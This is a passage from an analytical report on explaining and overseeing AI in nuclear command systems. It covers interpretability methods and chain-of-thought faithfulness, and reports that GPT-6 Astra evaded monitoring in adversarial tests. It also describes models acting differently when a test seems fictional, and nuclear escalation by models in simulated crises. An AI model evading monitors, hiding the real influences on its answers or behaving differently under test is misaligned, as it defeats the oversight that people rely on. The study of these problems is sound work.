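Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. To build a probe for "exercise", developers would collect passages about exercises and passages about real operations, record the activations for each, and fit *w* and *b* so that the score separates the two groups.

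Probes take little compute and can work well. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes performed well, even on requests unlike those in the training data.

A probe detects only the concept its developers chose in advance, and a high score doesn't show that the model used the concept. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, demonstrated the second problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They gave a Claude model passages in Spanish and found an internal pattern for the word "Spanish" during four tasks. They then replaced that pattern with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from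 García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although the "Spanish" pattern had been present during that task too.

The planners could face the same problem. A probe might detect the concept "exercise" while the model was writing its summary, even though the sentence about preparing to fire did not depend on that concept.

The tool that Gurnee and colleagues used, the Jacobian lens, does not require anyone to choose a concept beforehand. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the words the model is likely to produce, now or later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 sample texts to get one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. They then scored every token in the model's vocabulary:

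scores = softmax(*U* · norm(*J h*))

*U* is the table the model uses to convert its final activations into token scores. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the results into proportions that add up to one. The output is a ranked list of words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual prompts with a known intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

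These word patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they had a large influence on reasoning. In another test, the researchers built probes for the unspoken intermediate steps in 90 prompts and split each probe into the part that overlapped with the word patterns and the rest. Swapping the overlapping part changed the answer as expected on 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so on only 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the word patterns fixed. Much of what a probe detects may therefore have little effect on the answer.

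The lens lists single tokens but does not show how they relate. If the planners saw "brigade", "exercise" and "launch", they could not tell whether the model had treated the exercise as an innocent explanation or as cover for an attack. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Well-practised computations can also bypass the word patterns. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that watching these patterns would detect every dangerous plan.

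The lens did help researchers interpret safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the list while a model was being tested, and suppressing the corresponding patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had missed. A military developer could look for such words during a wargame, because good behaviour in a scenario that the model represents as fictional is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real crisis.

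Outside evidence on the lens is mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, agrees with the main claims and predicts that the lens will be useful but limited in practice, for example for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour during an audit. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an independent replication of some findings on a model whose parameters are public. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong forum post, reports that an older and simpler method beat the lens at all 11 layers of a small model and at 22 of 23 layers of a larger one.

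GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the failure may be weak evidence about the latest models. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have such word patterns. The result still matters for NC3, where a developer might choose a small model that can run on isolated hardware. The developer could not assume that the lens would work on that model.

### Breaking a computation into named parts

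Engineers cannot simply label each neuron in a language model, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. A **sparse autoencoder** tries to separate the concepts again. It converts the activations *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

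*f* = max(0, *E h* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *D f* + *c*

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few describe any one token. People then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "Texas" or "military exercise". The name is their interpretation, and it may fit only some of the cases in which the feature is active.

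In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used **attribution graphs** to study how features affect one another, which a list of active features does not show. They trained a model similar to a sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to replace most of the neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features in this replacement model increased or reduced the activity of others, and which led to the output.

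Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This test is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph alone, because the researchers predicted the effect of the change before making it.

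Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" that represent the difference. The method also does not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. In the brigade example, the graph would not show why the model did not attend to the exercise announcement, which might be the important question.

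The work is also slow. Anthropic wrote that it took a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. If fifty words take three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, forty reports of 250 words each would take 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. It would probably take longer, because a long text has many more possible connections between its parts. Software could reduce the time by doing some of the analysis.

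Sparse autoencoders have also done badly at a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues found that probes built on an autoencoder's features did worse than ordinary probes, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of request. One plausible reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction discards information that an ordinary probe can use. The DeepMind team responded by giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against using them to detect a concept that developers can name in advance, but it doesn't rule out using them to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for.

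### The reasons a model writes down

Many current models write out a **chain of thought**, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because each new token depends on the tokens before it. If a model writes that the brigade has moved under an announced exercise plan, that sentence becomes part of the input for its conclusion. The chain of thought is the only one of these forms of evidence that a planner could read without training.

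But a model can complete several steps without writing any of them, so an overseer can't read them in its output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 directly. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the model's reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

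In the brigade example, the equivalent of a hint might be an analyst's note that the commander expects an attack. The note could push the summary towards "preparing to fire" while the written reasoning cited only reports of troop movements. The reasoning might be accurate, and a planner who checked each report would still not learn about the note.

Without planted hints, the measured rates of unfaithful reasoning are lower. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and wrote a different justification each time. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to contradictory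 answers, so it could miss a hidden influence that favored X in both questions. The low figures therefore do not cancel out the high ones from the hint experiment.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning and other records. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card, which calls the decrease "substantial". Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring in tests that instructed it to do so.

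OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that drop could reflect weaker detection rather than better behaviour, although the monitors can check a model's actions as well as its written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading that reasoning.

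Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design also alarmed safety experts because OpenAI used looped Transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a word. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A defence ministry that relies on a model's written reasoning has no control over such design choices unless its contracts cover them, and it would have to measure monitorability again with each new model.

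### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, collected about 780,000 words of written reasoning from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as they played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

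On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and selected an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without the numbers Payne used to rank them. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being accidentally replaced with a more extreme action. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that the change was unintended.

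| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 64% | Twice, through accidents |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

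These rates are weak evidence of what the models would advise in a real crisis. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would still split this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 6% of the time. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

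GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline is still a useful warning for anyone testing a planning tool. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which reaches 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. A developer who tested it only without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious, but decisions after a missile warning always have a deadline.

One game shows how easily a reader can misjudge a model's stated reasons. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign, which Payne ranks at 725, and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". The game's accident rule then changed the result to all-out nuclear war, ranked at 1,000. GPT-5.2 had selected the action it announced, but someone who read only the announcement and the outcome would conclude that it had lied. In three footnotes, Payne states that GPT-5.2 chose all-out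 war in its two most extreme games, but in the main text he attributes both outcomes to accidents.

It is harder to establish whether the models' stated reasons caused their choices. Payne argues that they at least partly did. Each model wrote its assessment before selecting an action, and the software passed that text on to the next stage, so the model could not have written the assessment afterwards to fit the action. Claude's stated limits also matched its behaviour, since it threatened strategic nuclear strikes but never launched an all-out war. But GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was getting worse and then selected a restrained action anyway. Payne suspects that training had made it reluctant to escalate, but he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

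A model's written assessment may not have led to its decision, even if the model wrote the assessment first. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku composing rhyming couplets and found, in about half of the poems they examined, that features for a possible final word were active before the model wrote the line. A model in Payne's game could likewise have represented a nuclear strike internally before it wrote the assessment that seems to lead to one.

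An experiment could partly settle whether a model's written assessment affects its action. Researchers could stop a game after the assessment, replace "their threats are a bluff" with "their threats are credible", and let the model continue. If the action changed, the written assessment had an effect. If the action stayed the same, the original reasoning probably did not decide it. A full answer would also require access to the model's activations from before it began the assessment, which companies do not normally give to outside users of their commercial models.

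### What a developer and a duty officer could use

A developer with several months could start on the brigade problem without looking inside the model. The team would prepare several hundred sets of reports, each with and without an exercise announcement, and compare the summaries. If the announcement made no difference where it should have, a probe could help show why. A low score for "exercise" would suggest that the model had not registered the announcement, which might call for clearer formatting or more training examples. A high score would suggest that the model had registered the announcement without using it, and the team would need to look more closely at how the model weighs evidence.

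Attribution graphs could then suggest hypotheses about shortened versions of the worst failures, which the team could test by suppressing a feature and checking whether the summary changed as predicted. All of this requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic (2025) has released software that draws attribution graphs for popular models with public parameters, but for a closed commercial model the developer would need the vendor's help. The team should also repeat the tests with a deadline in the prompt.

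A duty officer has no time for any of this. The obstacle is interpreting the output, not computing speed, at least for the Jacobian lens. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis*, another LessWrong post, finds that running the lens alongside a small model adds almost no delay if engineers limit it to a small list of words. But the officer would still have to decide what an output such as "exercise, launch, brigade" meant.

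She could read a short chain of thought in a minute and use it as a list of claims to check against the original reports, but it would not show what the model had left out. She would learn more by having the software generate the summary again with the exercise announcement removed from its input and its random settings fixed, so that chance did not alter the wording. If the conclusion changed, the announcement had mattered, but if not, the model might have ignored it or another report might have contained the same information. In about the same time, she could open the announcement and compare its dates with the brigade's movements, and she would learn more about whether the brigade was preparing to fire.

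## How people use machine explanations under time pressure

An explanation is worth showing to a watch officer only if it helps her make better decisions. Most experiments have had disappointing results. Explanations tend to make people more willing to accept a machine's answer whether or not it is right, and they help mainly when they let people check the answer faster than they could work it out themselves. Most of the participants were volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks, so accidents involving trained military crews are important additional evidence.

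People can trust a machine too much or too little. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when someone does nothing because the machine gave no alert. **Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer could believe a false alarm, overlook an attack that the software missed, or dismiss a true warning.

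### When people catch a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate apartment prices. All versions of the model made the same predictions and differed only in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see how the model combined them. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs became better at predicting its output, which is the test of understanding that Weld and Bansal propose. But they were no more likely to follow the model when that would have helped them. People who could see the model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

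This result complicates the case for interpretable models in a command centre. The participants saw the model's real computation, so even a faithful explanation can distract a person from an error.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations in 2021 with an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. In many earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people defer to it improved their results. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

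In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues also found that a language model's explanations increased people's reliance on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2023 series of studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI also highlighted its route, because checking the route for walls was much less work than solving the maze. People also checked more when they stood to earn more.

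A missile alert can come with an explanation that the officer can check. If the display shows that a radar in Alaska should have detected an object by now but has not, she can call the radar crew. A picture of influential pixels gives her nothing comparable to check, even if it passes the faithfulness tests.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy's. Participants practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft from a partly obscured picture. After most answers, they received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

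People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 25% at its peak, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject.

The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it appears. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two options, and someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice. Also, changing an answer was a mistake only when the advice was wrong. Very few participants were at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 answered both of its quiz questions correctly.

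Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

Both percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in 8.3% of their answers and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and sex.

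Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion the larger problem. That figure is probably too high. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and an AI gave the advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519. The published percentages are based on 516 trials, so they seem to include trials when the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who then kept a correct answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

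Participants in both experiments learned only whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and received no reason for any particular recommendation. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they believed the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they did not, while the public reacted almost identically to both descriptions. A single line about a system's test record may therefore help people with the right preparation.

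### From volunteers to a warning crew

A warning crew could be better or worse at using AI than these cadets. The crew knows its equipment, follows checklists and can telephone other sites, whereas the cadets worked alone on a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. But the cadets' mistakes had no serious consequences, and fear and fatigue may weaken habits that work in a classroom.

The participants also had to answer before they saw any advice, which may partly explain the low error rates at West Point. In a real command centre, an officer often sees the alert first, so she has no judgement of her own to compare with it. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because no trial tested whether people would notice something the AI had failed to mention.

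Another difference is that the advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, while a launch detector might correctly identify hundreds of test launches a year. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good record on routine launches could therefore make a crew less alert to a mistake about an unusual one.

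People may trust a system too much at first and too little later. Horowitz (2026) warns that overconfidence could be dangerous if a launch-detection algorithm has been trained on too little data and can be hacked. He adds that as a technology improves, people may at times trust it less than it deserves. A crew might believe a new model too readily until its first false alarm, then discount it even after engineers had fixed the fault.

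### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system.

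According to the recordings, the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up as it approached. One operator reported a transponder code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still interrogating the airport area after the airliner had left. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain concluded that he was under attack.

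Kahn and colleagues describe the case as algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This overstates Aegis's role, since it supplied measurements and the crew decided what the aircraft was. But the investigators concluded that a captain who had relied only on the system's data might not have fired.

The crew needed a better view of the evidence. An explanation of the software's reasoning would not have helped, because the software had not decided that the aircraft was hostile. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so his staff had to read it from small displays and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigation led to a recommendation to put altitude on the large screens.

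A line reading "climbing for five minutes, civilian transponder" might well have changed the outcome. It might also have made no difference, because the crew expected an attack and had already misreported correct numbers. An officer did suggest the aircraft could be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him.

### One minute for a Patriot crew

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the programmed criteria. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its own equipment was faulty. The Patriot crew inferred that a missile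 was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

In this case, a stated reason could easily have reinforced the mistake. "Fast, descending towards the battery, no friendly reply" would have accurately described why the computer raised the alarm, and each part was true. The inquiry found that the criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

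The crew would have gained more from a warning that a returning jet could fit the same criteria, and from knowing how many seconds they had left before they had to fire, than from a description of the classification rule. The battery also lacked a full communications link that might have given it more information about friendly aircraft, which no description of the rule could have supplied.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a complicated series of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and the usual practice was to favour its automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

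The Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, false alarms would have been about as common as real attacks, though many sorties never came near a battery. Crews trained to react quickly and trust the system had little reason to consider how rare missiles were compared with aircraft, and the computer's classification did not include that information.

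### What commanders come to believe

The Patriot crews at least knew that a computer had classified the track. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) is concerned with influence that is harder to notice. He argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI that changes the information around a decision, speeds up the decision, shapes "what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly acts on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

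Shanahan said that the most advanced models increase the familiar risk of automation bias and also create a more insidious one, which he called "epistemic capture". The phrase is open to interpretation, but it seems to describe a problem that ordinary checking would not solve. An officer with automation bias fails to compare an output with other evidence, whereas an officer subject to epistemic capture could compare them carefully and find that they agree, because AI had selected or summarised the other evidence too.

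CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a near miss in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot drew on classified and public information and invented the conclusion. The analyst then used AI to put the finding in the standard format and sent it up the chain of command.

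Commanders believed the report, and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. The account relies on unnamed sources, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that the Pentagon did not comment. It is also unclear what anyone had checked before the report reached the people preparing to board.

The chatbot had misled the commanders, but they were not fully captured in the sense above, because officials could still return to original evidence that contradicted it. They also had more time than they would have had with a missile in flight. If AI had also produced the underlying records, the same check might have reinforced the error.

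False intelligence is much older than chatbots. In 2002, human analysts helped persuade American leaders that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons. AI makes it easier for one person to turn a guess into a document that looks like every other assessment. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

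The Pentagon's priorities make this indirect route more plausible. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Those activities produce the assessments that a president's advisers bring into a crisis.

In his 2025 article, Shanahan called for analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. Such a disclosure might have prompted commanders to check the ship report sooner. But it will become less informative as more analysts use generative AI. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the department's GenAI.mil platform within five months. If most reports carry the same warning, readers will probably stop noticing it. Linking each important claim to the original intercept or image would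 let readers check the claim against its source.

### Training, display design and judging first

Shanahan's concerns do not show that people are bound to defer to software. The West Point results are the best evidence that military preparation might help, because the difference between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for several other factors. But nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the two groups took the survey at different times. The public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training caused the difference. An experiment that gave the training to only half of a group of officers would be more convincing.

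The Patriot inquiry found that the crew had learned to recognise general types of threat, but that their training had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. This suggests that such training should cover specific threats and false alarms. Instructors could plant wrong classifications in exercises so that crews learn to recognise persuasive mistakes. The exercises would need separate equipment, because simulated data appeared on NORAD's live display in 1979.

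Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that display designs work best when they encourage people to think critically and verify outputs independently. Explanations that are simplistic or that demand a lot of mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

Requiring people to give their own answer before they see the machine's can encourage independent thought. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with about 200 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tried making people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. Participants liked them less, though, so a contractor that designed a display around users' preferences might remove this protection.

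A warning centre could apply this by having the radar crew record whether its data show a missile before anyone there sees the combined score. The crew's judgement would then be more independent of the score, and the officer in charge could see when the two disagree. Recording a yes or no takes a few seconds, which is an acceptable delay, but people who have committed to "no missile" may be slower to accept a correct alarm. That effect needs testing with real crews, because missing an attack could be as serious as believing a false alarm.

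### What fits into a few minutes

Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 400-word explanation would take an officer 100 seconds to read. If she had two minutes, she would have 20 seconds left to check anything. The table rates forms of explanation by whether she could act on them in that time. The ratings are inferences from the experiments and accidents, because no published study has compared these forms with a nuclear warning crew.

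| What the display shows | What the officer can do with it | Use in a few minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor's report and working status | Telephone a site or look at its raw data | High |
| One or two measured facts that conflict with the alarm, such as a steady climb | Compare them with what an attack would look like | High |
| Known lookalikes and the time left before a decision | Consider another cause and wait if she can | High, if engineers prepare the list beforehand |
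| A short statement of the system's test record | Adjust how much weight to give the alarm | Moderate; she should know it before her shift |
| A claim linked to its original source | Open the source and read one passage | Moderate, if the source is short |
| A short rule list or scorecard | Find the condition that triggered the alarm | Moderate, if she has learned the rules |
| A confidence score alone | Accept or doubt it | Low |
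| Highlighted pixels or a page of generated reasoning | Judge whether it looks plausible | Low, and possibly harmful |

For the hot spot in the silo field, a useful message might read: "Infrared only. Alaska radar working, no object detected, detection expected within 90 seconds. Brush fires have caused similar alerts." It takes about five seconds to read and tells the officer what else could have caused the alert and when to check again. Engineers would have to update the expected detection time and the known causes of false alerts whenever a new booster, sensor or software version changed them.

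## Why systems must adapt and what changes when they do

A warning system that never changes becomes less reliable as missiles, sensors and enemy tactics change. But when the software is changed, explanations and test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. Most of this evidence still applies if the software only re-estimates the background brightness, but almost none does if a supplier replaces the whole model.

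### What makes a fixed model out of date

The hypothetical rule list for radar tracks classified an object as a ballistic missile if it was above 100 km and faster than 3 km/s. A hypersonic glide vehicle spends much of its flight in the upper atmosphere, where it can manoeuvre, so it could be fast enough for that rule but too low. The list would then classify it as "an aircraft or something else". Hays lists hypersonic weapons with new attack profiles among the threats that American NC3 must now handle but that its Cold War designers did not envision.

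Sensors change as well. According to Saltini and colleagues, the latest AN/TPY-2 missile-defence radar, delivered in May 2025, has new gallium nitride arrays that increase its range and sensitivity. Like the planned infrared satellites, such an upgrade can cause distribution shift for a model trained on older data. Ageing hardware can also cause model errors, for instance if an infrared detector's readings gradually become too high. A method may also stop working once enemies learn about it, because they design decoys to defeat the defender's methods.

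Jamming or physical damage can cut communication links that a fixed routing plan relies on. Hays suggests that AI could detect such disruptions and reroute messages faster than human operators, and that after a nuclear strike it could recommend routes through rarely used assets. Engineers could not write a separate plan for every pattern of damage, because even a network of 20 links, each either working or broken, has more than a million possible states.

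A frozen model also gives an enemy time to find its weaknesses. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) recommends building several different models and regularly modifying or rebuilding them, so that an enemy who obtained one could not fully rely on it in battle.

Some calls for adaptation don't require the software to change. Saltini and colleagues infer from open sources that the Nuclear Posture Review's phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" means a move away from fixed flight profiles, towards AI tools that continually generate and reprioritise strike options. A program with fixed rules can also produce a new plan from new information, just as a route planner finds another way when a road closes.

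### Five kinds of adaptation

The mildest kind adjusts estimates under fixed rules. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, predicts where an object should be and then moves that prediction part of the way towards each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the variance of the prediction, which measures its uncertainty, and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 200 km with a variance of 9, and the radar measures 206 km with a variance of 27. Then *K* is 0.25, and the new estimate is 201.5 km. The estimate may change several times a second, but the formula stays the same, so an engineer can reproduce any output from the numbers at that moment. The test results remain valid as long as the object moves roughly as the filter assumes. If a glide vehicle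 turned sharply, the estimate would lag behind it.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* measures the benefit of scheduled retraining for a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. It uses AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who was admitted above one who was not. Without retraining, a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data averaged 0.875 over the next six years. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and every three months to 0.892, so doubling the frequency brought no further benefit.

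The unchanged model's AUROC was slightly higher over those six years than on its training data, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the increase in error.

Laboratory instruments pose a problem similar to that of ageing sensors. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a model that screens for antibiotic-resistant bacteria with an instrument whose readings drift. Under the paper's protocol, engineers retrain the model every six months, or immediately if its performance misses a preset target. They install a new version only if it ranks recent samples at least as well as the current one. A new version could meet that condition while relying on different evidence, which would make old explanations wrong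 without any drop in performance. The protocol also depends on confirmed results for the bacteria, and a warning centre would have no such results for attacks.

Retraining may also leave old weaknesses in place. Feldman and colleagues point out that engineers who adapt a public model to a military task often change only a small part of the network, so an enemy who has studied the original may still know how to fool the new version.

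With online learning, the parameters may change after every batch of images, so there is no settled version for engineers to approve.

A system can also change its behaviour through memory or context while its parameters stay fixed. If the software around a language model stores notes from earlier shifts and adds them to each new request, the model may answer the same question differently tomorrow.

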